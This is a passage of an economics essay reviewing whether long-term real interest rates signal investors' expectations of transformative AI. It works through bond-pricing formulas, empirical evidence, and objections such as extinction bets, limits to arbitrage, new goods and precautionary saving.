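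An optimist who expects to be extremely rich in 2045 and a pessimist who expects to be dead would both demand a very high yield on a bond maturing that year. Andrews and Farboodi make the same point with a model in which, after some unknown date, owning assets no longer affects anyone's welfare. Bond prices in the model depend on when investors think that date will come, not on whether life afterwards is wonderful or has ended, so an outsider could not tell from a high yield whether investors were hopeful or afraid.

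If AI goes well, companies' demand for loans should push rates up too. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) predicts high interest rates partly because the world would want to invest heavily in chips, electricity and whatever AI could help produce. In a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin agreed that this reinforces his own argument. He cited Meta, which had just borrowed about $27 billion in a single bond issue while building data centres.

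The Ramsey formula treats the whole economy as one household that plans far ahead. Chow and colleagues check whether the result holds in other models. When people face risks to their own incomes and cannot borrow freely, they save more, which lowers the interest rate. But in the standard version of this model, an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as in the Ramsey formula. Growth also raises the rate in models where each generation saves for its own old age.

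The paper also describes exceptions. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that raises everyone's consumption doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. The same is true if inventors keep creating new goods that people badly want. In either case, investors who expected abundance would not save less, and only the fear of extinction would raise rates.

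Another worry is that the gains might go to a small elite while everyone else keeps saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors influence bond prices more than poor ones do, so the elite's wish to spend would outweigh everyone else's saving. They add that the economy could hardly grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people. Several models challenge this reply, including Maresca's later one, in which the risk-free rate falls.

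### What a bond yield reveals

Take a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in T years and nothing before then. If investors see no chance of transformative AI, they want a yield of r₀ and will pay e^(−r₀T) for the bond. (This assumes continuous compounding, which gives slightly lower yields than yearly compounding.) Now suppose they come to think there is a chance p that by year T a dollar will be worthless to its holder, through death or through abundance. The dollar is then useful in only a fraction 1 − p of the futures they consider possible. If nothing else has changed, they will pay

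(1 − p) · e^(−r₀T)

A bond with a yield of y costs e^(−yT). Setting the two prices equal and taking logarithms gives

y = r₀ − ln(1 − p)/T

The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so the yield rises with p. If p is 50% over thirty years, the price of a thirty-year bond halves, which adds 0.693/30, or 2.3 percentage points, to its yield. The same probability over ten years adds 6.9 points to the yield of a ten-year bond. If p is 20%, the yields rise by 0.7 and 2.2 points respectively.

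The chance of transformative AI within thirty years is at least as high as the chance within ten. Someone who puts the chance at 20% within ten years and 50% within thirty should require about 2.2 percentage points more annual yield on a ten-year bond and 2.3 points more on a thirty-year bond.

Solving the formula for the probability of an upheaval within T years gives p = 1 − e^(−(y − r₀)T), where y is the actual yield and r₀ is the yield in a world without AI. Nobody can observe r₀. At the end of 2022 the ten-year and thirty-year US real yields were both 1.6%. If both would have been 1% without AI, the implied chance of an upheaval was 6% within ten years and 16% within thirty. If both would have been zero, the chances were 15% and 38%. A modest error in r₀ therefore changes the thirty-year estimate a lot. The ten-year yield is better evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with a belief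 that transformative AI was probably less than a decade away.

### When abundance is finite

A dollar is worthless to someone who is dead, but to someone who has become rich it is only less valuable. If AI makes bondholders k times as rich as they would otherwise have been, a dollar keeps k^(−γ) of its value to them, and the formula becomes

y = r₀ − ln(1 − p + p · k^(−γ))/T

The table shows how many percentage points this adds to a thirty-year yield when p is 50%.

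| Effect of AI on bondholders | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as rich | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 times as rich | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 times as rich | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dead | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

When γ is 1 or more, becoming ten times as rich reduces the value people place on a bond nearly as much as dying does, but becoming that rich takes time. If the economy grows at 30% a year instead of 1.8%, people are 11.5 times as rich after a decade as they otherwise would have been, but only 1.6 times as rich after two years. So if AI arrives in year 28, a thirty-year bond loses all its value if the AI kills everyone that year, but only part of it if the AI makes everyone rich.

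The formula also explains why 31% is a poor guide to what interest rates should be. That figure assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 30% or 2% for the next thirty years, the real rate should be a little over 5%. This is far below the midpoint between 31% and 3% because investors still want savings for the half of futures in which they don't become rich.

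### From AI forecasts to interest rates

Chow and colleagues put published forecasts of AI into a model of this kind. Ajeya Cotra had forecast transformative AI by estimating when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. Based on her 2022 estimates, they assumed that the chance of transformative AI arriving is 2% a year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They also assumed that its arrival has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The 15% came from the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the FTX exchange. They set ρ at 1% and γ at 1.

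The thirty-year real rate in the model is 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. The essay also gives results for earlier and later dates.

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Increase in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.1 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

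The bond formula gives almost the same increase, 3.3 percentage points. Cotra's yearly probabilities compound to about 63% by the end of 2052, and −ln(1 − 0.63)/30 ≈ 0.033. The model's increase is slightly smaller because in some of the futures where AI goes well, people have little time to get rich before the bond matures.

This also explains why the chance that AI kills everyone hardly matters in the model. Raising it from zero to 100% increases the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, while the forecast date has a much larger effect. The result also mostly holds under pessimistic assumptions about the rest of the economy. When the authors added a 20% chance that growth would stop by 2053, which they considered unrealistically high, Cotra's probabilities still raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points.

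### Real rates and expected growth

The model assumes that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier research found only a modest link, or even a negative one, but that it used shorter-term interest rates or other measures of expected inflation.

Chow and colleagues began with inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, with data going back as far as 1985. They compared the real yield at the end of each year with economic growth over the next ten years. For the US and Britain, they also looked at growth over the next fifteen and twenty years. Higher yields preceded faster growth. On their fitted line, the US ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British yield of −0.2% predicts 0.7%.

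They warn against taking these predictions too seriously. Their US data begin in 1999 and cover little more than two non-overlapping decades, although a chart with a dot for every year makes the sample look larger. Populations also aged and retirements lengthened over the period, which probably affected interest rates. The authors found a similar pattern between nominal rates and nominal growth in 39 countries since 1954, but consider it much weaker evidence because swings in inflation can drive both.

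For the paper, Chow and colleagues devised a better test, comparing real rates with the growth that forecasters expected at the time rather than the growth that happened later. They used about thirty years of surveys, covering 89 countries, from Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly asks professional forecasters what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. To measure real rates, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from nominal yields. In both cases they also subtracted an estimate of government default risk.

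The table shows how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rises, on average, when expected growth is one point higher.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Nominal bonds, consumption growth | Nominal bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
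| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The authors trust the changes more than the levels, because their estimates of default risk may be persistently too high or too low for some countries. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. If the Ramsey formula is right, γ is therefore about a half, which is at the low end of the usual range. The earlier table shows that abundance raises yields less when γ is low.

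Changes in expected growth explain at most 10% of the variation in how real rates changed. The forecasts in the sample also moved very little, and the sample excludes cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep unusual observations from distorting the results. Transformative AI would raise growth by about 28 percentage points, and nobody can check whether the relationship holds that far outside the data.

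It is also hard to show that the growth forecasts cause the change in rates, since other news could move both. In the November 2023 draft, the authors planned to address this by studying patent announcements, which raise expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to the bond market, but they had not finished the test. The abstract of a later version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi, who cite the June 2026 version, describe its cross-country findings as correlations.

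### Saving and the risk of death

Evidence on extinction is harder to find, because nobody has a record of how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues therefore look at people whose life expectancy changed. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places earlier than others, and people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, also in Malawi, researchers gave more accurate estimates to people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

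Other studies have found similar results. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each additional year of life expectancy increased the time people spent in education by 3%.

These studies are good evidence that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner. But several measure schooling rather than financial saving, and none measures an interest rate. A change in saving among some households in Malawi would be too small to affect interest rates.

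The fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison because it affected whole countries at once, but Chow and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the evidence. In the essay, they write that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In the November 2023 draft, they write that Americans saved more when they thought it more likely, citing a 1990 survey of 431 people and data from across the Cold War, but they report the opposite pattern in a comparison of 19 richer countries. Even a consistent finding would be hard to apply to AI, because a nuclear war might leave survivors who need their savings.

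### Yields in early 2023 and two ways to read them

The thirty-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, above its average of 0.7% for the year. It had been below zero in March, when the ten-year real yield was below −1%. Austria had issued a hundred-year bond that yielded less than 3% even before subtracting inflation. Real yields never exceeded 5% in any of the inflation-linked data that Chow and colleagues used.

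US real yields rose by about two percentage points during 2022, a year of rapid AI progress. The authors thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

They were most confident about the near future. If investors had seen a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, thirty-year real rates should have been 6.5 percentage points higher, but no such rise had occurred. They said only that investors did not seem to think transformative AI particularly likely in the next thirty to fifty years.

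One interpretation is that investors were right and transformative AI was far away. The authors leaned towards this view because, if it were wrong, many skilled investors would be overlooking an enormous profit. They gave examples of market prices reflecting information that almost nobody knew. In 1954, after the US tested hydrogen bombs, the share price of lithium producers rose by 461%, while the shares of companies that produced other candidate metals did not move. The economist Armen Alchian concluded that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret at the time. But the lithium traders only had to work out something that had already happened and could expect to profit from it soon, whereas buyers of thirty-year bonds would have to predict a technology that did not yet exist. The authors called for more research on how well markets forecast distant events.

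The authors did not rule out the other possibility, that investors were wrong. They described their argument as one model among several to consider when forecasting AI.

Low rates are much better evidence against explosive growth than against a milder boom. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that growth of 5% a year would be astounding for the US but hard to detect from interest rates. If each point of growth adds about half a point to the real rate, as in the paper's data, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% would add about 1.6 points. Real yields rose by more than that in 2022 alone, apparently for other reasons.

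### Betting against long bonds

Anyone who thought investors were wrong could bet against them. If investors later came to expect transformative AI, real yields would rise and the prices of long-term bonds would fall. Chow and colleagues therefore suggested selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about making such a bet against thirty-year bonds.

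The potential gains are large because the bonds have long maturities. A thirty-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end, costs e^(−30y) per dollar of that payment, where y is the yield. A one-percentage-point rise in the yield multiplies the price by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, a loss of about 26%. A rise of three points, roughly what Cotra's forecast implied, would cost the holder 59%.

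The essay uses a simpler rule, multiplying the rise in yields by the bond's duration, which is roughly the average time until its payments arrive. For a fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds with a duration of 20 years, a rise of three percentage points implies a 60% loss. This rule exaggerates large falls because each further point of yield takes a percentage off a price that has already dropped. The exponential formula gives a 45% loss, so a short seller would make about a quarter less than the essay suggests.

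The authors estimated the size of the whole opportunity from the $17 trillion of US government bonds in private hands, which had an average duration of four years. A three-point rise in yields would reduce the bonds' value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to run. Counting only those bonds, the authors put the opportunity at $1 trillion.

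The bet could still fail for someone who is right about AI. Yields might fall before they rise, and a short seller who runs out of cash would have to close the position at a loss. AI might also kill everyone before investors realise what is happening. The authors thought this would happen only if AI took over very suddenly and markets were very inattentive. Borrowing cheaply to spend or donate now avoids the problem of investors realising too late, because the borrower benefits from the money straight away and does not need anyone else to change their mind.

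Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the thirty-year real yield was 2.75% by the end of March 2026. Someone who bought a thirty-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond at the end of 2022 would have lost about 23% of its real value by then, if its yield had risen to the same level. A short seller would have profited, but this would not show that investors had started to expect transformative AI. Halperin thought monetary policy had probably caused most of the rise in rates since the pandemic.

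### Why look at bonds rather than shares?

In an appendix to the essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that it is futile to look for signs of AI in the share prices of chipmakers and technology companies, as many people do. Their main reason is that extinction would make shares worthless. News that AI is coming sooner might make investors more hopeful about profits but also more afraid of dying, so share prices could rise or fall. Interest rates should rise in either case.

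Even if AI goes well, its developers may not keep the profits. At the time, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might seize a company that built such powerful AI. The developer might also be unlisted, as OpenAI was, in which case its success might not show up in any share index.

Faster growth also has an uncertain effect on share prices because it raises interest rates along with profits. Suppose a share pays a yearly dividend D that grows at the same rate g as the whole economy. With no uncertainty, its price is D/(r − g). If r = ρ + γg, the price becomes

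D / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ at 3% and γ at 1, the share costs 33 times its dividend whatever the growth rate. If γ is 2, a rise in growth from 2% to 4% reduces the price from 20 times the dividend to 14 times. If γ is 0.5, the same rise doubles the price, from 50 times the dividend to 100 times. (The appendix mistakenly states that higher growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, the inverse of γ, is above one. It should be below one.) The authors report that the economist John Cochrane considers falling share prices the realistic case.

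One reader of the appendix replied that semiconductor shares are still a useful signal, because most large chipmakers are listed, are hard to displace, and tend to do well when people expect to need more computers. He also said he was comparing them with other shares. Higher interest rates lower all share prices, so a chipmaker that rises relative to the market probably does so because investors expect it to earn more.

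This answers the objection about interest rates, but such a comparison cannot show whether investors fear extinction. Andrews and Farboodi show that when two assets pay out in the same year, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which money still matters. If investors came to believe there was a 50% chance that everyone would be dead by 2045, they would pay half as much for a dollar of either Nvidia's or a supermarket's profits in that year. The price ratio would not change, but the yield on a government bond maturing in 2045 would rise.

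## 2023 to early 2025: objections to reading AI forecasts from bond yields

Bond yields reflect what investors expect only if investors act on their expectations, by trading or by changing how much they save. *AGI and the EMH* drew more than a hundred comments, many from readers who thought people expecting transformative AI would do neither, or too little to affect prices. Other critics accepted that investors would act but doubted that they would save less.

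### Bets that never pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the commenters, has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He imagined a trader who knows for certain that humanity will die out in 2030. Shorting bonds would benefit this trader only if other people came to expect the same thing and sold their bonds early enough for the trader to spend the profit. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely, because people rarely agree on what will happen in two to four years. A bond trader who had heard the warnings would expect to gain nothing from betting on them correctly and to be embarrassed and fired if the bet was wrong. He wrote that even in the last week, the best-informed traders would just start their holidays early.

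Prices usually anticipate events because people who trade on them early make money once everyone else sees what happened. Someone who foresaw a pandemic could expect others to notice it within months, but after an extinction nobody would be left to notice or to pay. So in Yudkowsky's view, low yields show only that traders do not expect the fear of extinction to become widespread within a few years, not whether extinction is coming.

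An investor who expects abundance has a milder version of the same problem, since they may hardly need the profit by the time they receive it. If they are wrong, they will have lost money they still need.

Either investor can spend more now, but this barely affects interest rates. The world saves roughly a quarter of what it produces, or more than $25 trillion a year. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion a year would reduce world saving by 0.004%. A trader who is repeatedly right can reinvest the profits until their trades are large enough to move prices, but the billionaire's spending produces no profits to reinvest.

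Chow and colleagues replied that this argument would rule out every bet on a mispriced asset, since all such bets depend on the price eventually correcting. Their reply is only partly convincing, because with most assets an event that everyone can see forces the correction, and a sudden extinction would not do so in time.

Another commenter gave a better answer, which is that AI might speed up growth, or contribute to terrorism or war, well before it could kill everyone, so investors would have time to change their minds. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in ten years, and that five years from now investors come to see a 50% chance that it will make money worthless before a certain bond matures. The bond's price halves, and a short seller has five years to spend the gains. Suppose also that the short seller loses 10% to fees and price movements if beliefs don't change. The bet is worth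 making if the chance that beliefs will change is more than one in six. If investors would come to see only a 20% chance of money becoming worthless, the chance that beliefs will change has to be more than one in three. Neither case requires everyone to agree that they are about to die. Traders who expect the change will also start selling before it happens, which brings the price down sooner.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs a hedge fund that reportedly had $1.5 billion by September 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), Halperin said that Aschenbrenner had cited the interest-rate argument and expected rates to rise as bond traders began to take AI seriously.

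Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds for a sudden takeover that almost nobody sees coming, and low yields are poor evidence against one. They are better evidence that investors do not expect a visible boom or a growing danger, because a trader who foresaw either could make a profit in time to use it.

### When only a minority believes

People who expect transformative AI, and expect to profit from it in time, may still have too little money to affect prices. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* wrote that market prices are "aggregations of traders' cognition" and guessed that almost no trader had any estimate of when AI would transform the economy. Another commenter, who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, said that nobody in that market was discussing AI as a cause of much faster growth, and that traders there rarely considered events more than a year or two away, even those with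 known dates, such as Italian elections or the Y2K bug.

Many of the largest bondholders could not easily act on a belief that transformative AI is near. A pension fund has to prepare for the pensions it owes in 2050, whatever its manager thinks about AI. Banks hold government bonds partly to satisfy regulators. A reader of the appendix on share prices by Chow and colleagues added that investment firms pay traders to choose between assets, not to work out whether clients should stop investing and spend their money.

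Bond yields may barely change if only a few investors expect AI to cause an upheaval. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that asset prices reflect roughly an average of investors' views, weighted by their wealth and willingness to take risks. Suppose investors with 1% of the money see a 50% chance of an upheaval within thirty years, and everyone else sees none. The weighted average is 0.5%, which adds less than 0.02 percentage points to a thirty-year yield. If those investors had 20% of the money, they would add about 0.35 points.

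A minority of investors who correctly expect transformative AI can become richer than others, but slowly. If their wealth grew 30% a year faster than everyone else's, their share of all wealth would take about twelve years to rise from 1% to 20%. Betting against bonds would not produce that growth, because such bets pay little until other people change their minds. Shares in chipmakers can pay off much sooner, because they rise whenever AI companies sell more than investors expected. Investors who expect transformative AI therefore have good reason to buy these shares instead, and bond yields may be among the last prices to reflect their view.

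Chow and colleagues responded that some very rich investors already held the belief. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within six to twelve years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank had raised $100 billion for a technology fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But these investors bought technology companies, and even $100 billion is small compared with the market for US government bonds.

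Halperin's more general reply is that prices depend on the marginal trader, who is just indifferent between buying and selling, rather than on the typical investor. People who have studied a subject for thousands of hours should be more willing to bet on it, so they should have a disproportionate influence on prices. This mechanism works well when they can borrow enough to make large bets and the bets pay off quickly, but neither is true of bets on AI thirty years ahead.

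Both sides cited past cases in which investors had been slow to react:

- **Covid-19.** One commenter recalled that friends were stocking up on supplies by 6 February 2020, but US share prices did not start to crash until 20 February. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for good evidence that the virus was spreading.
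- **The financial crisis.** Some traders foresaw the collapse of 2008 and made fortunes, but they did not have enough money to correct prices beforehand.
- **Elections.** Halperin noted that four years before a US presidential election, betting markets give people with no real chance better odds than they deserve. Correcting the odds would mean tying up money for four years to make a small profit.

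Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. If investors did misprice Covid, they corrected the mistake within weeks. The AI case is more like the election example, except that investors may have to wait up to thirty years, and Halperin accepts there is good evidence that mispricings last longer when bets take longer to pay off.

This objection seems to me the strongest of those about trading, but it weakened as AI became famous. By 2025 nearly all professional investors must have heard of the idea. Halperin said that year that investment banks' and consultancies' ten-year growth forecasts had hardly changed on average, though a few individual forecasters had become much more optimistic. Most investors had apparently either rejected the idea or not worked out its implications. Low yields are therefore good evidence of what mainstream investors think, which a survey could also reveal,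 but weaker evidence that they are right.

The hedge fund trader also thought that the US Federal Reserve would stop rates from rising. If long-term rates jumped ten years before an AI boom, borrowing would become expensive while the economy was still ordinary. The Fed would respond by cutting short-term rates and perhaps buying bonds, and the short sellers would lose money. But cutting the short-term rate by two percentage points for three years lowers the thirty-year average by only 0.2 points. Large bond purchases could lower long-term rates more, and even if they could not hold rates down for decades, they could easily ruin a short seller who had borrowed heavily.

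### Would people who fear extinction spend more?

Some readers doubted that people who expected the world to end would save less. Savings won't matter if the world ends, they argued, so people should plan for the futures in which they survive. These readers overlooked the enjoyment people get from money they spend before the end, but they were pointing to a real weakness in the argument from bond yields, which an example can show.

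With no interest and γ set at 1, a household with $3 million that has to last fifty years would normally spend $60,000 a year. If it learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years, its best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for five years and, if it survives, about $55,000 a year after that. Standard theory therefore predicts that its spending will nearly double. Yet switching to the new plan benefits the household only as much as spending 3% more every year under the old one. Many households would not bother to switch, especially if they dreaded being poorer in old age. If most people reacted this way, a widespread fear of extinction might hardly affect interest rates.

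Chow and colleagues reply in their November 2023 draft that even if households don't look ahead, investors can. This is convincing for a boom, because once people feel richer they will save less and short-term rates will rise, so investors who foresee this will demand higher long-term yields in advance. The reply doesn't work for a sudden extinction, because there would be no later period of high short-term rates for investors to anticipate.

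The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. A reader of *AGI and the EMH* pointed to a chart in which government interest rates seemed to barely move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If bondholders had seen a 10% chance of dying soon, the ten-year yield should have risen by about one percentage point. Another reader noted that the chart seemed to show nominal rates, though it is hard to see why expected inflation would have fallen just enough to hide a rise in real rates. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that shares in companies based in likely targets of Soviet missiles did worse than others during the crisis. So some investors took the danger seriously, even if they responded by choosing different shares rather than by saving less.

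Borrowing is another obstacle. Someone who expects to be dead or rich by 2045 would want a large loan due that year, but almost no bank lends unsecured money for fifteen years or more to people who want to spend it or give it away. A lender who accepts investments as security may demand repayment if the investments fall in price, even if the borrower's forecast later proves right. Commenters thought student loans came closest to this kind of loan.

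But people don't need a loan to spend money they already have, and people with savings own most long-term bonds, directly or through funds. In the models with borrowing limits that Chow and colleagues review, the interest rate depends on the person who most wants to save. In that case, the question is whether savers put less aside, and a few do. Halperin mentioned that Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, had told NPR that he and his wife were putting less into their children's college funds. Others Halperin knew in San Francisco were saving more because the future seemed so uncertain.

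### New goods

One exception to the theory, the arrival of new goods that people badly want, grew into an objection of its own.

Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, asks his audience to imagine that the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, could buy only horses. Each extra horse would add less to its owner's welfare than the last, and welfare would approach a ceiling. Many people today seem to be above that ceiling, since they would not give up medicine and smartphones for unlimited horses. New products raise the ceiling and give people new reasons to want money.

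Trammell's model assumes that people divide their spending equally among all available products. Suppose someone spends $100 a day, $10 on each of ten products, and then becomes twice as rich. If there are still ten products, they spend $20 on each, and with γ = 2 an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much as before. If there are now twenty products, they spend $10 on each, and an extra dollar is worth the same as before. If there are forty, they spend $5 on each, and an extra dollar is worth four times as much, even though they are richer.

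An extra dollar's value therefore depends on consumption per product. If n is the yearly growth in the number of products, the Ramsey formula becomes

r = ρ + m + γ(g − n)

When n equals g, growth doesn't affect the interest rate. When n is larger than g, the rate falls because people save for the better things that are coming.

Nicholas Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), brought the objection to a wider audience. He used the example of televisions, which have become cheaper and much better. If goods mostly improve in quality while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today, so people should save more. He concluded that falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

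Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that this was one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He was not persuaded, because new goods have appeared throughout modern history and real interest rates have still tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. A commenter on Decker's full post, *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, agreed that new goods had "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the tendency for extra money to matter less as people get richer. The commenter still saw low rates as evidence that most investors did not expect AGI soon.

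Trammell's formula suggests that the historical estimate by Chow and colleagues may already include the usual effect of new products. Suppose γ is really 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and the number of products by 1.5%. Growth then adds 2 × (2% − 1.5%), or one percentage point, to the interest rate. An economist who ignored new products would conclude that γ was 0.5, which is about what Chow and colleagues found when they compared real rates with growth forecasts. If AI increased both kinds of growth in the same proportion, a rise in consumption growth from 2% to 30% would still add 14 points to the rate. The number of products would have to grow by 29.5% a year to cancel the rise completely.

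That is possible, since AI might be better at inventing things than at producing more of what already exists. Halperin knew of no good study of how much past growth came from new goods and wished someone would do one.

Longer life is the good most likely to change the result. If a treatment in 2045 costs a large fortune and adds decades of healthy life, it makes sense to save for it now. Halperin replies that after years of rapid growth people would be rich enough to afford it anyway. Whether they would depends on the price, since saving now would help if the treatment cost thirty years' income in 2045 but not if it cost a month's.

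New goods also make it harder to define fast growth. Statisticians calculate GDP growth as the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows that this measure can slow even when productive capacity accelerates greatly. Suppose the output of all existing goods doubles every year, but people spend 99% of their money on a new good whose output grows by only 1%. Measured growth is then about 2%. Trammell returned to this problem in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). If he is right, investors could foresee a technological revolution without forecasting anything like 30% growth, and a model that defines transformative AI by its effect on GDP would not capture their expectations.

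New goods do not weaken the link between extinction and interest rates, so low yields would still suggest that investors were not very worried about extinction. However, low yields would be weaker evidence against coming abundance.

### Saving in case things go badly

In the near term, AI may make people worry about losing their jobs more than it makes them hope for wealth or fear death. One commenter on *AGI and the EMH* predicted that worries about unemployment, ruined industries and war would dominate the next ten years, and that people would save more and borrow less. Such precautionary saving lowers the interest rate by ½γ²σ², where σ is the uncertainty of growth. A rise of Δg in expected growth adds γΔg to the rate, so σ² must rise by 2Δg/γ to keep the rate unchanged. The table shows how far σ would have to rise from its historical US value of 3.6% to offset faster expected growth.

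| Rise in expected growth (percentage points) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 18% |
| 28 | 106% | 75% | 53% |

To offset the effect of even a one-point rise in growth on real interest rates, consumption would have to become at least three times as volatile as it was between 1889 and 1978, a period that included the Great Depression. Ordinary year-to-year uncertainty therefore seems far too small to offset the effect of transformative AI.

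However, the formula assumes that each year's surprise is independent of the last. Investors may instead be unsure whether growth will be fast or slow for the next thirty years, and errors in that forecast add up over time. With γ = 1, this uncertainty cancels the effect of a 28-point rise in average growth on the thirty-year rate if the standard deviation of that average is about 14 points. That figure sounds far more plausible than 75%, but the bell curve is a poor guide to extreme outcomes. Nearly all of the cancelling effect comes from its extreme tail, where consumption shrinks by about a quarter every year for thirty years.

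Chow and colleagues point out that if AI makes people richer in some futures and poorer in none, the interest rate must rise. Uncertainty about the size of the gains can shrink the rise but not reverse it. The rate can fall only if bondholders fear ending up poorer than they would have been without AI.

That fear can have a large effect even if the feared outcome is not very likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI makes money almost worthless to savers, by making them rich or by killing them. If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved, so a 10% chance of losing half their income is enough to offset the 30% chance. If they might lose three-quarters of their income, a 2% chance is enough. If γ is 1, the chances would have to be 30% and 10% respectively. An engineer who expects AI to take over programming, and does not own much of the AI industry,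 could easily put the chances that high.

Halperin accepts that such fears could lower interest rates, and counts inequality among the best objections to his view. But he told the Future of Life Institute that the fear might pass. If people expect five years of insecurity followed by five years of rapid growth, the insecurity lowers the ten-year rate and the growth raises it. Short-term yields could then be low and long-term yields much higher. Whether this happens depends on who owns the wealth and how much they save, and economists have since tried to model these factors directly.

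Of the five objections, this one and the argument about new goods most weaken the theory itself, because they give reasons why yields might stay low or fall even if every investor expects transformative AI. The other three give reasons why yields might not reflect what well-informed people believe.

### Halperin on the gap between San Francisco and the bond market

By September 2025 Halperin disagreed with bond investors, telling the Future of Life Institute that he was substantially more optimistic about transformative AI than they seemed to be. After about a decade studying monetary policy, he now spent at least half his time on the economics of AI. He called this a reallocation of possibly his most valuable asset, his own labour.

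He still found interest rates useful, mainly as evidence against very early dates for transformative AI. They made him much more confident that events would not follow *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. He acknowledged that AI could transform the world without rates moving first, for example if a small team developed it in secret, or if robots built a separate economy that did not make people richer. But he thought it much more likely that rates would rise well beforehand, and said they might already have begun to.

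When Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center in March 2026, bond yields still did not match expectations in San Francisco, where people were staking their careers and tens of billions of dollars on another industrial revolution. The thirty-year real yield was at its highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. The interviewer suggested that one side would eventually have to be proved wrong, perhaps through bankruptcies. Halperin disagreed, because he thought AI companies could make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s without economic growth coming anywhere near 30%. Much faster growth could still follow twenty years later, he thought, if machines took over nearly all human work.

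The two sides' numbers remain far apart. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that money will be worthless within thirty years should want a thirty-year yield 5.4 percentage points higher than it would be without AI. The 2.75% yield that Halperin quoted was little more than one point above the yield at the end of 2022.

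## 2025 and 2026: models in which interest rates soar, and models in which they fall

Chow and colleagues mostly reason about a single household representing everyone. It earns all the wages and owns all the machines, so when AI takes over a job, the household loses a wage but gains a profit. Real people own very different amounts of capital, and some may lose a wage without gaining anything. Since 2025, several economists have built models in which AI enriches some people more than others. In one, the safe one-year rate rises to 16%, and in another, the risk-free rate falls to about zero.

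### When unequal gains matter

Suppose workers earn 60 this year and owners of capital earn 40. In ten years AI will have doubled total income to 200, but workers will earn only 40 and owners 160. Nobody has any pure time preference, and γ = 1.

A household whose income rose in line with the average would want a real yield of about 7% a year on a ten-year bond. Owners, whose income will quadruple, would want about 15%. Workers, who will be a third poorer, would accept −4%, losing some of their savings in order to have money when they need it more.

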